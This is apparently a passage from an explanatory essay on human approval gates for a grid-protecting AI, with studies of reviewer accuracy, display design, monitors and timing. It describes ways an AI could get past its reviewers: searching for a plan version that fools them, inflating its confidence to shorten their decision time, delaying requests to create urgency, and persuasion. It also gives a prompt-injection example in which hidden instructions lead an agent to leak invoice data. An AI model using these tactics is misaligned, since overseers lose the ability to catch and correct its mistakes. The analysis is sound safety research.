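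These duties don't apply yet. In July 2026, the EU postponed them to December 2, 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, including those in electricity supply, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. The Act also sets no minimum rate at which overseers must catch errors, so an operator could train its engineers to be aware of automation bias without finding out whether they still approve bad plans.

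For some systems that identify people from biometric data such as their faces, Article 14 generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. How much a second reviewer helps depends on how good the first one is. If reviewers make their mistakes independently, two who each catch 13.6% of bad requests together catch about 25%, and two who each catch 59.6%, as in Yan's test, together catch about 84%. Two engineers on the same shift would probably make some of the same mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller.

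### A gate that rarely opens

Defenders of approval gates can reply that most of this evidence comes from people who face constant requests, whereas a protective AI might ask only once a year. The engineer it asks wouldn't have approved fifty shell commands that morning, and a request to black out a region would hardly look routine. Developers who routinely approve commands still reject 39% of plans, which suggests that people pay attention when a decision is large enough. In the clinical evidence, acceptance was also higher among clinicians who received fewer reminders per visit.

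This is a good reason to set the impact threshold high, but the plan rejection rate is weak support for it. A developer can reject a plan because she wanted something else, without noticing any danger in it. When Wu and colleagues asked developers why they step in while an agent is working, 65% said that the agent had misunderstood the task and 54% that it had chosen a poor approach. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. People are evidently good at noticing that an agent isn't doing what they asked. But the engineer has to notice that a plan to do exactly what she wants, stopping an attack, is based on a false alarm.

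High stakes don't reliably make people review requests more closely. Wu and colleagues' survey included 65 developers who worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. For six of the seven types of action, these developers reported approving without close review more often than other developers did. The survey data were self-reported, and the sample was not representative.

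People don't automatically scrutinize requests more when they see fewer of them. In another part of Yan's study, participants first set rules for what the assistant could do, which reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9. They approved 66.8% of the out-of-scope actions they saw, compared with 40.3% for people who had to decide on everything. The two groups didn't see the same requests, since the rules had already settled some, and Yan did not assign everyone at random. Still, people who had set rules may have felt that they had already made the important decisions.

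The system may also request approval more often than its designers intend. In the earlier example, only one of the 10,000 actions had a truly large impact, but the impact estimator's false alarms produced about 40 other requests. The engineer would correctly approve most of them, and learn from each one that approving is safe.

If the gate rarely opens, the engineer gets little practice. Suppose it opens once a year, one request in five is for a wrongful intervention, and five engineers share the job equally. On average, each engineer receives a request every five years and one she should refuse every 25 years, so she might see no more than one wrongful request in her career. She also has little chance to learn from her mistakes, since the result of a blackout may not show whether it was needed.

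The operator can't measure her performance from real cases either. Estimating her catch rate to within about 10 percentage points takes around 100 bad requests, which would take 500 years to collect at one every five years.

Drills can supply the missing practice. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends inserting known bad outputs and replays of near misses among the requests, then measuring how many the reviewers catch. It also recommends limiting how many requests each reviewer handles in a given period. If requests exceed the limit, the system has to slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more reviewers. A grid operator could send each engineer 20 simulated requests a year, which is far too few to cause fatigue. The gate would hold the simulated commands whatever the engineer decided, so a mistake would harm nobody.

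Some drills have to be requests the reviewer should approve, or she will learn to refuse everything. She also must not be able to tell a drill from a real request. But if she receives 20 drills a year and one real request every five years, she knows any given request is about 99% likely to be a drill. She may then take the real one less seriously, or treat it as a test she passes by finding a fault. The operator could partly correct for this by having her explain each decision and reviewing the explanation with her, as long as the drills are realistic enough to teach her something about real attacks.

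## Can a person judge a plan made by a more capable system?

A rested engineer who reads every line of a request can still approve a bad plan. She may not understand it, or the AI may persuade her to approve it. Sending her fewer requests would not solve either problem.

People can often judge a plan that they couldn't have devised, just as almost anyone can check a finished sudoku that they couldn't have solved. When an AI asks to black out a region, the engineer can check that the listed breakers would cut off the right substations and that crews could restore power within six hours. But the case for the blackout also depends on a prediction that the attack would otherwise spread. If the AI understands the attack much better than she does, she may have no way to check that prediction before she has to answer.

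### Seeing the outcome in advance

Bostrom considered a "genie-with-a-preview", an AI that shows its user the likely results of an order and asks for confirmation before acting. In a related proposal, a separate AI that only answers questions forecasts what a more powerful AI would do. People could look at pictures of the predicted future, statistics about how well its inhabitants live, and biographies of a few of them. The forecasting AI could also point out things nobody had thought to ask about.

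Bostrom thought using such a preview would be prudent if one were available, but he had reservations. An AI that has come to value carrying out its orders for their own sake would ignore a later command to stop. People might also misuse the preview by sending plans back until every detail of the future suited their current tastes. He suggested giving the reviewer a simple veto that she could use only a few times before the project ended.

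*Superintelligence 15*, a set of notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, raises a more basic problem. The future is too complicated to show in full, so the AI has to summarize it and point out the details that matter to the person. It can point out a detail only if it knows that the detail might bother her. If the AI is wrong about her values and doesn't know how, its summary may leave out the thing that would make her refuse. The grid AI might correctly forecast six hours without power and a defeated attack, but fail to mention a clinic with no generator because it doesn't know that the clinic matters.

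### Asking further questions

Questions let the reviewer look for what the summary left out. Safe planning, as defined in *Safe plan identification and verification* (Yudkowsky, 2016), requires the AI to find an acceptable way to do its task without bad side effects. The user must also be able to confirm this by asking a series of further questions. Yudkowsky presents this as an open problem and gives no solution.

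The engineer could ask which hospitals would lose power, what evidence would show that the alarm is false, and what would happen if she waited ten minutes. But she has to know enough to ask the right questions, and the answers come from the AI that made the plan.

An AI may have a reason to influence the person reviewing its plan. In *User manipulation*, Yudkowsky warns that an AI whose goal involves steps that depend on its users has an incentive by default to change how those users behave. For example, an AI that takes instructions will expect to succeed more often if the instructions are easier, and one that needs approval will expect to succeed more often if its reviewer tends to agree. Arbital lists a related unsolved problem: how to have an AI explain something without choosing whatever explanation scores best with the listener. If training rewards the AI when engineers report that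 they understood, it may learn to give explanations that merely feel clear.

The AI can also mislead a reviewer through its choice of plan. In his exchange with Christiano on Arbital, Yudkowsky argued that a search for plans that people will approve may find an extreme one that they would approve by mistake. Suppose a careful engineer recognises 95% of bad plans. If the AI drafts 50 versions of a bad plan and can predict her response to each, there is a 92% chance that at least one would fool her (1 − 0.95⁵⁰), assuming that her mistakes on different versions are unrelated. The AI shows her only a version that fools her, so the log contains no earlier refusals to warn anyone.

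Christiano accepted that something could go wrong if an AI optimized its plans to avoid objections, but said that this optimization should never happen. Any training that rewards the AI for approved plans creates some pressure to optimize in this way, which makes it harder to avoid.

### A harmless step that completes a forbidden plan

An approval prompt often shows only the next step, so the reviewer may not see the part of the plan that matters. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. The agent reads a vendor's note that contains hidden malicious instructions, and copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor, the agent may send files, and the file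 name looks ordinary, but sending the file would give the auditor the raw rows, which the user prohibited.

The paper calls this a cumulative authorization failure, in which a permitted action completes a forbidden sequence. The steps don't need to have a large combined impact, unlike the isolated substations that add up to a blackout. A grid AI might make a routine request to reactivate one maintenance account. If it had earlier given that account access to every company's control systems, approving the request would complete the seizure.

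The proposed remedy is a display called the Cumulative Consent Ledger. It quotes the user's original restriction, lists what the agent has done so far, and shows the exact action awaiting approval. A short statement above the decision buttons connects these three items by explaining that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The ledger doesn't label the action a violation, and the reviewer can open the records behind each claim.

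The researchers tested the ledger with 80 unpaid volunteers, split equally among four displays. Each person made 12 decisions in about 20 minutes, for a total of 960, and half of the requests were unsafe. The first display gave a short description of the action. The second added the exact command, and the third also included the original restriction and a chronological log of events. The fourth, the ledger, contained the same facts as the third but organized them around the consequence.

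| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact command | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 seconds |
| Restriction and log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 seconds |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts, and the benefit of organizing them was less certain. After adjusting for differences between tasks and participants, the researchers estimated that the ledger reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the plausible range ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When a violation depended on a connection across several steps, people approved 7 out of 30 cases with each display, although 30 cases are too few to rule out a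 moderate effect.

The sessions were too short to cause much fatigue, but people still approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests when the display correctly stated the consequence.

### The monitor behind the ledger

The ledger's facts come from a monitor, a program that records the agent's actual commands and never reads the agent's own account of them. The monitor also tracks the origin of each file:

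ancestry of a new file ⊇ combined ancestry of all the files that went into it

The symbol ⊇ means "includes at least". If the agent reads the raw invoices and uses them to write report.csv, the monitor treats the report as derived from the invoices, even if it can't determine whether the agent copied anything. It then compares the planned action with the user's restriction and returns allowed, violation or unknown.

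In a separate test, the monitor flagged 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and returned "unknown" for the other six. It wrongly flagged five of 120 harmless actions. The researchers then let it block any action it flagged or marked "unknown". Out of 120 runs in which an agent encountered malicious content, the number ending in an unauthorized action fell from 52 to 6 for one small language model and from 58 to 7 for another. Each agent also completed four fewer of its 120 harmless tasks.

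The monitor needs good records and a clear restriction to work well. It normally caught 69 of the 80 violations that depended on earlier steps. It caught 51 with incomplete records, and 30 when the researchers removed the comparison with the user's restriction. Software can check a restriction such as "summary totals only", but no similar rule lets a monitor judge whether an attack on the grid is serious enough to justify a blackout.

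### Clearer displays and false confidence

The ledger study used correct statements of the consequences, so it doesn't show how people respond to an incorrect display. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on this from three studies of the web agent Magentic-UI, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

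In the first, participants used the existing display, a long list of the agent's actions with summaries. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In another, the agent's record listed three items in a shopping cart. The participant believed it, although the cart contained only two.

The second study compared three ways to summarize an agent's completed work. Participants found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process, and the most with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. When people wrongly accepted an answer, they often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

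Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then built a display around the checklist, with links from each item to the supporting evidence. When participants correctly rejected a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the old one. But their overall accuracy was only slightly higher, at 77% compared with 73%, a difference of two decisions out of 48. When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the old one. With only 12 participants, all these differences are uncertain.

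The checklist marked a requirement with a green tick if the agent claimed in its reasoning to have met it, even when the claim was false. This is the main danger when the system that needs approval also writes the case for it. Good design makes the AI's account easier to follow, whether or not it is true. If the grid AI mistakenly rules out an instrument fault, the request might show a tick beside "alarm confirmed", and the engineer may be more confident that the blackout is justified than if she had read the raw data.

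### An AI that argues for its own plan

A capable AI may also be more persuasive than any person the engineer has dealt with. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports on 18,978 text conversations in which AI systems and people tried to change others' minds. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the policy issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The debaters shifted agreement by 8.3 percentage points compared with a conversation about something neutral, and the AI systems shifted it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In another experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity, and AI increased donations by more than three times as much as professional fundraisers did.

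The AI seems to have won by writing more. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of factual claims in a conversation strongly predicted how persuasive it was, but people could barely tell which claims were accurate. The share of false claims had almost no relation to whether they felt their partner had made things up.

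An operator could therefore limit the length of the AI's requests and the speed of its replies. In one experiment, such limits made an AI less persuasive, though still as persuasive as a coached elite debater. A short length limit could exclude evidence that the engineer needs, so the operator might limit only the AI's arguments and not the attached records.

These experiments concerned political opinions and donations, and Hackenburg and colleagues instructed the AI to persuade. An engineer who is responsible for the grid and can consult its instruments may be harder to convince. The AI's advantage over human persuaders was smaller among people who knew more about the issue, but still more than 5 points. Most of the AI's effect on opinions disappeared within five to ten months, but this wouldn't help the engineer, whose approval takes effect immediately.

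### Evidence that the AI didn't write

The most obvious remedy is to give the reviewer evidence that the AI can't alter or select. The ledger study partly supports this, since unsafe approvals fell when people saw recorded facts. But no group saw the agent's own version of the same facts, so the study can't show how much of the benefit came from the records being independent.

In the grid example, the gate program could take readings directly from instruments and attach them to the request, along with a log of everything the AI has done. The engineer could also call a substation to ask whether the equipment is behaving as the AI claims. This evidence would help her catch false claims about the grid's current state, but it wouldn't verify a prediction about how the attack will spread. Attackers may also have tampered with the instruments.

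### A second system and more reviewers

Another AI could argue against the plan. The engineer might not think to ask about an instrument fault, but an opponent that had examined the same data could point to the sensor whose readings differed from the others. The case for this remedy is mostly theoretical. An opponent that always argues for refusal will attack good plans too, and if people can't tell which claims are accurate, the more persuasive system may win even when it is wrong. Two systems with similar training could also overlook the same fault.

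The second system might instead judge the plan itself. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested five AI overseers on 19 compliance cases, with and without a record of the procedure that another system had followed. The overseers caught violations almost perfectly, but they could always see a review that contradicted the conclusion. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a well-presented procedure could hide an error that no one has already pointed out. It also didn't test whether such an overseer would help a person decide.

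Several reviewers might notice different problems, especially if one knows the network, another knows cyberattacks and a third knows the region's hospitals. This claim also rests on an argument, whose strength depends on why reviewers fail. If 20% of bad plans are beyond anyone's understanding and each reviewer independently catches 60% of the others, one reviewer catches 48% of all bad plans and three catch about 75%. No number of reviewers could catch more than 80%. An AI that can persuade one reviewer may also be able to persuade all three with the same request.

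Adding reviewers also blocks more good plans if any one of them can refuse. People who used the ledger refused about 14% of legitimate requests. If three reviewers each refused independently at that rate, they would block about 37% of good plans, and a protective AI would often fail to act when it should.

### Approving the plan or the steps

Approving the whole plan at the start, instead of each step, wouldn't have prevented the failure in the invoice example. The original plan was to send totals to the auditor, and the agent departed from it only after reading the vendor's note.

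The evidence that plan-level approval improves human judgment is weak. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite earlier research in which involving users in planning did not lead them to trust an agent appropriately, and their own participants accepted wrong answers because the process looked sensible. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a comparison of ways to oversee agents that operate a computer, in which the choice of method affected how often people encountered problematic actions more than it affected their ability to correct them.

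An operator could use both levels. The engineer would approve a plan to disconnect named substations for six hours, with no change to who controls the equipment. The gate would then check whether each command, and its combined effect with the AI's earlier actions, stayed within those terms. If the AI tried to reactivate the maintenance account, the gate would stop it and show the engineer the earlier commands that had given the account its access. The monitor's results suggest that software can make this comparison well when the terms are explicit and the records are complete, but the engineer would still have to judge whether the blackout was justified.

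## What should happen when there is no time to ask?

An approval gate is useful only if the reviewer can answer in time. In the power-grid example, the operator has to decide beforehand how long the AI should wait for the engineer, and what it may do if she doesn't answer.

### How long is it worth waiting?

Suppose a threat is real with probability p and, if real, does h units of harm for every minute the AI waits. A wrongful intervention does W units of harm. The reviewer approves every warranted action and stops a fraction c of unwarranted ones.

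Asking her saves W whenever the threat is false and she notices, which is worth (1 − p)cW on average. Waiting t minutes for her answer costs pht on average, because the delay does harm only if the threat is real. Waiting is therefore better than acting immediately as long as:

t < (1 − p)cW ÷ (ph)

If p is 0.9, W is 600 and h is 10, it is worth waiting up to 6.7 minutes for a perfect reviewer. If the reviewer stops only 13.6% of unwarranted actions, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did, the limit is 54 seconds. The table shows how the limit changes with p.

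| Chance that the threat is real | Longest worthwhile wait, perfect reviewer | Longest worthwhile wait, reviewer who stops 13.6% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60 minutes | 8 minutes |
| 80% | 15 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 90% | 6.7 minutes | 54 seconds |
| 99% | 36 seconds | 5 seconds |

The formula is a special case of a method that Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed for choosing between a person and an automatic system. Their method requires the rate at which each one misses real failures and the rate at which each one responds to false alarms. It also requires the probability of a failure, and the costs and benefits of right and wrong decisions. If L is the loss from missing a real failure, the person is the better choice when:

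(1 − p) × W × (automatic false-alarm rate − human false-alarm rate) > p × L × (human miss rate − automatic miss rate)

An AI that acts on every alarm has a false-alarm rate of 1 and a miss rate of 0. The reviewer's false-alarm rate is 1 − c. If she never misses a real threat but takes t minutes to answer, replacing the harm from misses with the harm from delay, ht, gives the waiting formula.

The general version also accounts for wrongly refused blackouts, which the waiting formula leaves out. Suppose an unopposed attack would do 3,000 units of harm, and an engineer who catches every false alarm also refuses 2% of warranted blackouts. On average, those refusals add 54 units of harm (0.9 × 0.02 × 3,000), while catching false alarms prevents only 60. The longest worthwhile wait falls from 6.7 minutes to 40 seconds.

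A reviewer also needs time to think. Suppose she catches 60% of false alarms if she has five minutes, and none if she has less. Her review prevents a loss of 36 on average, but waiting five minutes causes a loss of 45, so the AI would do better to act immediately. A shorter wait wouldn't help, because she would catch no false alarms.

The limit applies to how much longer she will probably take to answer. If six minutes have passed without an answer, the AI can't get them back, so it should keep waiting if she is likely to answer within the next minute. But a long silence suggests that nobody is reading the request.

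### The AI's control of the clock

The AI itself usually supplies p and h, so it can shorten its own wait. If it raises its estimate of p from 90% to 99%, a perfect reviewer gets 36 seconds instead of 6.7 minutes. If it also doubles its estimate of h, she gets 18 seconds. An overconfident AI will shorten the wait in the same way without lying, so its reviewer will have the least time when the AI most needs correcting.

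The AI can also create urgency by asking late. If an attack takes ten minutes to spread and the AI spends nine of them improving its case, the engineer has one minute left to decide. An operator can discourage this by recording when the AI first received the evidence and comparing that with the time of the request. The operator can also set waiting times for each type of action in advance, based on drills and past incidents rather than the AI's estimate during an emergency.

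Waiting for an answer also does less harm when the AI asks early. At the first sign of trouble, the AI might think an attack is only 50% likely, and it would be worth waiting an hour for a perfect reviewer. By the time it is 99% sure, there is hardly any time to ask.

### When silence means no

An approval gate normally holds an action until somebody answers, so silence has the same effect as a refusal. That is harmless if the AI wants to send an email, but it can be disastrous if the AI is partway through a task. A gate that held a self-driving car's steering commands would crash the car on a winding road, which is also why doing nothing is a poor baseline for measuring impact there. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, extend the point to any ongoing task that is harmful to interrupt suddenly.

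When a car loses its driver, the safe response is usually to slow down and pull over, and somebody had to design that sequence of actions. An AI that runs a power grid needs a similar fallback. If it has opened one breaker and is waiting for permission to close the one that replaces it, the wait may leave a town without electricity.

Whether silence should mean yes or no for the blackout depends on what each mistake costs. If the attack would do H units of harm in total and nobody answers, refusing the blackout costs pH on average and carrying it out costs (1 − p)W. Carrying it out is better when:

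p > W ÷ (W + H)

If W is 600 and H is 3,000, the AI should go ahead whenever the threat is more than 17% likely to be real. The AI puts the likelihood at 90%, so going ahead looks like the obvious choice.

But the AI's record may not justify its 90% confidence. Suppose real attacks happen once every ten years, and the AI also raises one false alarm a year with the same confidence. Only one such alarm in 11 (about 9%) is real, so the AI should not act if nobody replies. When disasters are rare, even occasional false alarms can change whether the AI should act without a reply. An operator can check past false alarms against records, but has only the AI's word for its confidence on the night.

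### Approval given in advance

Power grids already cut off large numbers of people without waiting for human approval. Europe's grid runs at 50 hertz, and the frequency falls if generators suddenly produce less than customers use. If it falls too far, more generators disconnect to protect themselves and the system collapses. In under-frequency load shedding, automatic relays prevent this by disconnecting blocks of customers, starting at about 49 hertz in continental Europe. Engineers and regulators decide in advance how much demand to shed at each frequency, so nobody has to approve each disconnection.

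Load shedding is a form of pre-authorization, meaning approval given in advance for a defined class of actions under defined conditions. Pre-authorization suits emergencies that people understand well, that develop within seconds and that a simple instrument can detect. The people who approve the rule can study it for months, but they have to judge it without seeing the emergency in which it will be used.

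Load shedding, which disconnects customers to correct a shortage of power, was not designed for an emergency like the blackout in Spain and Portugal on April 28, 2025. EPRI (2025), an American electricity research institute, reproduces a timeline in which generators supplying 2.2 gigawatts disconnected in southern Spain between 12:32:57 and 12:33:17. Two seconds later, the frequency was falling and the peninsula was losing synchronism with the rest of Europe. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reports that load shedding operated in both countries but couldn't stop the collapse, because the underlying problem was excessive voltage. Disconnecting customers tends to raise the voltage.

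The cascade took about 90 seconds, according to the trade site Digital Substation, and cut off all demand in both countries, 25,638 megawatts in Spain and 5,900 in Portugal. No engineer could have reviewed a request in the final seconds. But the expert panel of ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, found many causes, including oscillations in the grid. These had begun about half an hour before the collapse, while people still had time to act.

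Pre-authorization therefore fails when the real emergency differs from the one people planned for. It can also fail if an attacker fakes the trigger, for instance by sending false frequency readings so that the relays cut off a city. Using an AI adds a further danger because conditions such as "a serious attack is under way" need interpretation. If the AI decides whether they hold, it is in effect approving its own action. A relay avoids this problem because it responds to a measured frequency.

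### Acting at the last possible moment

The waiting formula assumes that harm builds up steadily. In some emergencies the harm comes all at once, and waiting does no harm until then. An F-16 fighter heading for a mountain is undamaged until it hits, and its pilot can pull up until shortly before that.

The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system continually compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If the pilot hasn't reacted by the last moment when the aircraft can still recover, the system rolls it upright, pulls it into a climb and then returns control. The US Air Force began fitting the system to operational F-16s in 2014, and it has saved more than ten pilots, some of whom had lost consciousness in hard turns. The designers ranked not interfering with the pilot above preventing a crash, because pilots would switch off a system that kept taking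 control during deliberate low flying.

Waiting also gives the system strong evidence that the pilot needs help, because a conscious pilot who had seen the ground would already have pulled up. The intervention is brief, the pilot can override it, and a false alarm will normally do little harm.

A regional blackout lacks most of these advantages. Physics determines the last moment at which an F-16 can recover, but nobody knows the last moment at which cutting power would still stop a cyberattack. The engineer's silence is not evidence about whether the attack is real, because she may not have seen the request. A wrongful blackout also affects two million people for hours.

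### A chance to stop the action

An operator could have the AI wait for a set time, called a veto window, and then act unless a person has stopped it. This suits emergencies in which a delay of a minute or two is tolerable, a person is reliably watching, and failing to act would probably be worse than acting wrongly. Its weakness is that silence counts as approval even when the reviewer is absent.

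Suppose an engineer is at her desk 80% of the time and catches 60% of the wrongful interventions she sees. A veto window, which lets an action proceed unless she objects, stops 48% of all wrongful interventions. A gate that treats silence as refusal stops 68%, but it also blocks the 20% of warranted interventions that come up while she is away.

Missile defences use a similar arrangement, because an incoming missile may leave no time for anyone to authorize each shot. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires designs that allow people to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each engagement. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, corrects a colonel who claimed in 2021 that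 the policy at the time always required such approval.

New autonomous weapons generally need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. The directive exempts some defences against attacks that are time-critical or overwhelming in number. To qualify, a system must target objects such as missiles, not people, and must be defending a staffed installation or an occupied vehicle, ship or aircraft. Operators must also be able to stop it before it does unacceptable damage. The exemption covers only the senior review, so testing and legal requirements still apply.

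Under these limits, the exemption combines pre-authorization with a veto. Officials approve the type of target and the purpose in advance, while an operator supervises. More generally, the directive requires autonomous weapons to work within a time and area consistent with their commanders' intentions, and to stop or ask for further input if they can't. It also allows for the harm that inaction can cause, since reducing failures to an acceptable level doesn't mean never firing. But it excludes cyberspace capabilities, so it has no rule for an AI that defends a power grid through software.

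The directive may change soon. In June 2026, President Trump ordered an update to keep up with advances in AI, according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* gives the deadline as 90 days, which ended in early September, but no revised version appears to have been public by early December.

US targeting doctrine has moved further towards supervision. A Bloomberg story carried by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, describes an unpublished revision from April 2026 in which AI starts actions and people monitor them. The revision suggests that the speed of future war may require full autonomy, but warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously.

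### The Patriot shootdowns

Two accidents in the 2003 invasion of Iraq show how little protection a human supervisor may provide. On March 23, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as a missile attacking the battery's radar. A British inquiry found that the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They had been trained mainly to recognise general types of threat, not to identify false alarms.

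Ten days later, another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. A US Defense Science Board review concluded that the Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that its operators had been trained to trust the software.

A minute might be long enough for a person with an independent source of information, such as a working radio link to the aircraft, but it was of little use to people who had only the system's own classification and had learned to believe it. Coalition planes also flew tens of thousands of sorties during the invasion, while Iraq fired relatively few ballistic missiles, so even a low misclassification rate could endanger many friendly crews.

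The accidents are a reason not to count a supervisor's presence alone as a safeguard. They don't prove that the Patriot should have waited for more approval, since a real missile might have killed the battery's crew during the delay, and the Patriot also shot down Iraqi missiles in that war. Friendly fire is still a concern in the current revision of the directive, and Senator Gallego's office published a letter asking how the updated version would prevent autonomous systems from attacking American personnel.

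### When delay is worth the risk

Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at the warning centre near Moscow, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles. He also distrusted the new system, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. Investigators later concluded that sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the alarm.

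Petrov judged the warning against his idea of what an American attack would look like, which the warning system didn't take into account. The case doesn't show that his judgment alone prevented a war, because he couldn't launch missiles himself and his superiors might have rejected the warning even if he had reported it as real.

The waiting formula explains why missile defence and nuclear retaliation need different rules. If an interceptor doesn't fire in time, people die who could have been saved, so h is high. A wrongful shot may kill an aircrew, which is terrible but limited. A retaliatory launch can't stop missiles already in flight. A country that waits may lose some of its ability to retaliate, but a wrongful launch could start a nuclear war. W is so large that even a small chance of a false alarm justifies waiting, perhaps until the first missile lands.

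Several governments have committed in principle to human control over the use of nuclear weapons. The United States promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to the president's decisions on using nuclear weapons, and Britain and France made similar commitments that year. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. No outside body enforces these political promises, and they don't ensure that a leader would have enough time, or information that no AI had filtered, to make a real judgment.

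### Buying time

An AI can sometimes take a small, reversible step that slows the threat while people decide about the larger step. For the power grid, it might cut the data links between the companies' control systems. That would make it harder for the attack to spread, but the power would stay on and engineers could reconnect the links within minutes.

Suppose this holding action reduces the attack's harm from 10 units a minute to 2, while the loss of coordination costs 1 unit a minute whether or not the attack is real. If h′ is the reduced harm and k is the cost of holding, the longest worthwhile wait becomes:

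(1 − p)cW ÷ (ph′ + k)

With the earlier figures, a perfect reviewer is now worth waiting up to 21 minutes for, rather than 6.7. The engineer who needs five minutes to catch 60% of false alarms also becomes worth asking, because her review still saves 36 and the wait loses only 14.

Holding actions suit threats that spread through a few known connections, and they are useless if the damage is already everywhere. They can also cause harm. Engineers who lose the data links may be unable to see a second failure in the next region, and attackers might provoke the AI into cutting the links for that reason. Calling these actions "reversible" can also be misleading. Workers can close the breakers again after a blackout, but restoring power took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain in 2025, and a hospital patient could die in that time.

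The operator has to limit how long a holding action lasts. If the AI can renew it indefinitely, a temporary step could become permanent without anyone's approval, but if it expires automatically, the attack may resume while the engineer is still asleep. The best compromise may be to let the AI renew it once and require a person to approve any further renewal.

### People on standby

The simplest way to get faster answers is to pay someone to be ready. A reviewer who is already at a screen and familiar with the current state of the grid might respond within a minute or two, whereas an engineer called at home could take half an hour. Staffing one seat around the clock requires more than four people working 40 hours a week each. That is a modest cost for a national grid, which already has staff in its control rooms day and night.

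Standby reviewers can help in emergencies that last from several minutes to hours, but not in one like the last 20 seconds of the Iberian collapse. They also spend nearly all their time waiting. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating an industrial process can increase problems with its human operators instead of solving them. The usual approach leaves abnormal conditions to the operator, who then gets no practice at normal work but has to take over when the work is hardest.

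A second reviewer can answer when the first is absent. If each has an 80% chance of answering within five minutes, independently of the other, there is a 96% chance that at least one will. But a cyberattack could cut off both by disabling the phones or the request system. The operator should therefore test the link regularly and give the reviewers a way to communicate that doesn't depend on the grid's own network.

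When a reviewer doesn't answer, the request can go to someone else instead of counting as approved or refused. A September 2026 Pentagon memo on counter-drone equipment does this for administrative decisions. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, officials who get no answer within 30 days must notify the secretary's office. The memo also tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment, and allows temporary approvals when tests suggest the risk is manageable. It covers getting equipment into service, not decisions to fire, but the same procedure could run in minutes.

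### The regional blackout with a deadline

For the threatened power grid, an operator could combine these arrangements according to how quickly each decision is needed.

| Proposed action | Before anyone answers | If nobody answers within ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Shed customers when the frequency falls | Relays act automatically | Relays continue under their fixed rules |
| Cut the data links between companies | The AI may do this immediately | The AI may renew it once |
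| Black out the region | The gate holds it | The gate allows it only if independent instruments confirm the attack |
| Seize every company's control systems | The gate blocks it | The gate still blocks it |

When the AI detects the attack, it cuts the data links and sends the request to the engineer on duty. If she doesn't acknowledge it within a minute, the program calls a second engineer. In the earlier example, waiting ten minutes with the links cut causes a loss of 28, and a reviewer who catches 60% of false alarms prevents a loss of 36. If the links stayed open, the same wait would cause a loss of 90.

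If neither engineer answers, the program needs other evidence that the alarm is real. The operator could pre-authorize the action only when instruments at two companies, on equipment that the AI can't alter, show breakers opening without a command. This evidence only has to raise the probability of an attack above the 17% break-even point. It could do so even though most of the AI's alarms are false, as long as false alarms rarely meet the condition.

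Attackers who control instruments at two companies could still use the rule to cause the blackout themselves, and an attack that damages transformers without opening any breakers would never meet the rule's condition. The operator can add triggers to catch more kinds of attack, but each new trigger gives attackers another way to cause a blackout.

The AI should never be allowed to seize the whole grid just because nobody has answered its request by a deadline. A blackout is harmful, but engineers can still end it. After a seizure, they might not be able to correct the AI's mistake, so W could include everything the AI did afterwards. Waiting might let the attack spread to every control room, and in a bad enough case the seizure would have been the right decision. The operator accepts that risk for the same reason governments accept a delay before nuclear retaliation.

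## Do penalties and approval work better together?

An approval gate can keep an AI from seizing a power grid, but it doesn't affect the thousands of smaller actions that no engineer reviews. An impact penalty does affect them, but in the earlier example no penalty weight made the AI choose the regional blackout needed in response to the attack. Designers could combine the two to address both problems.

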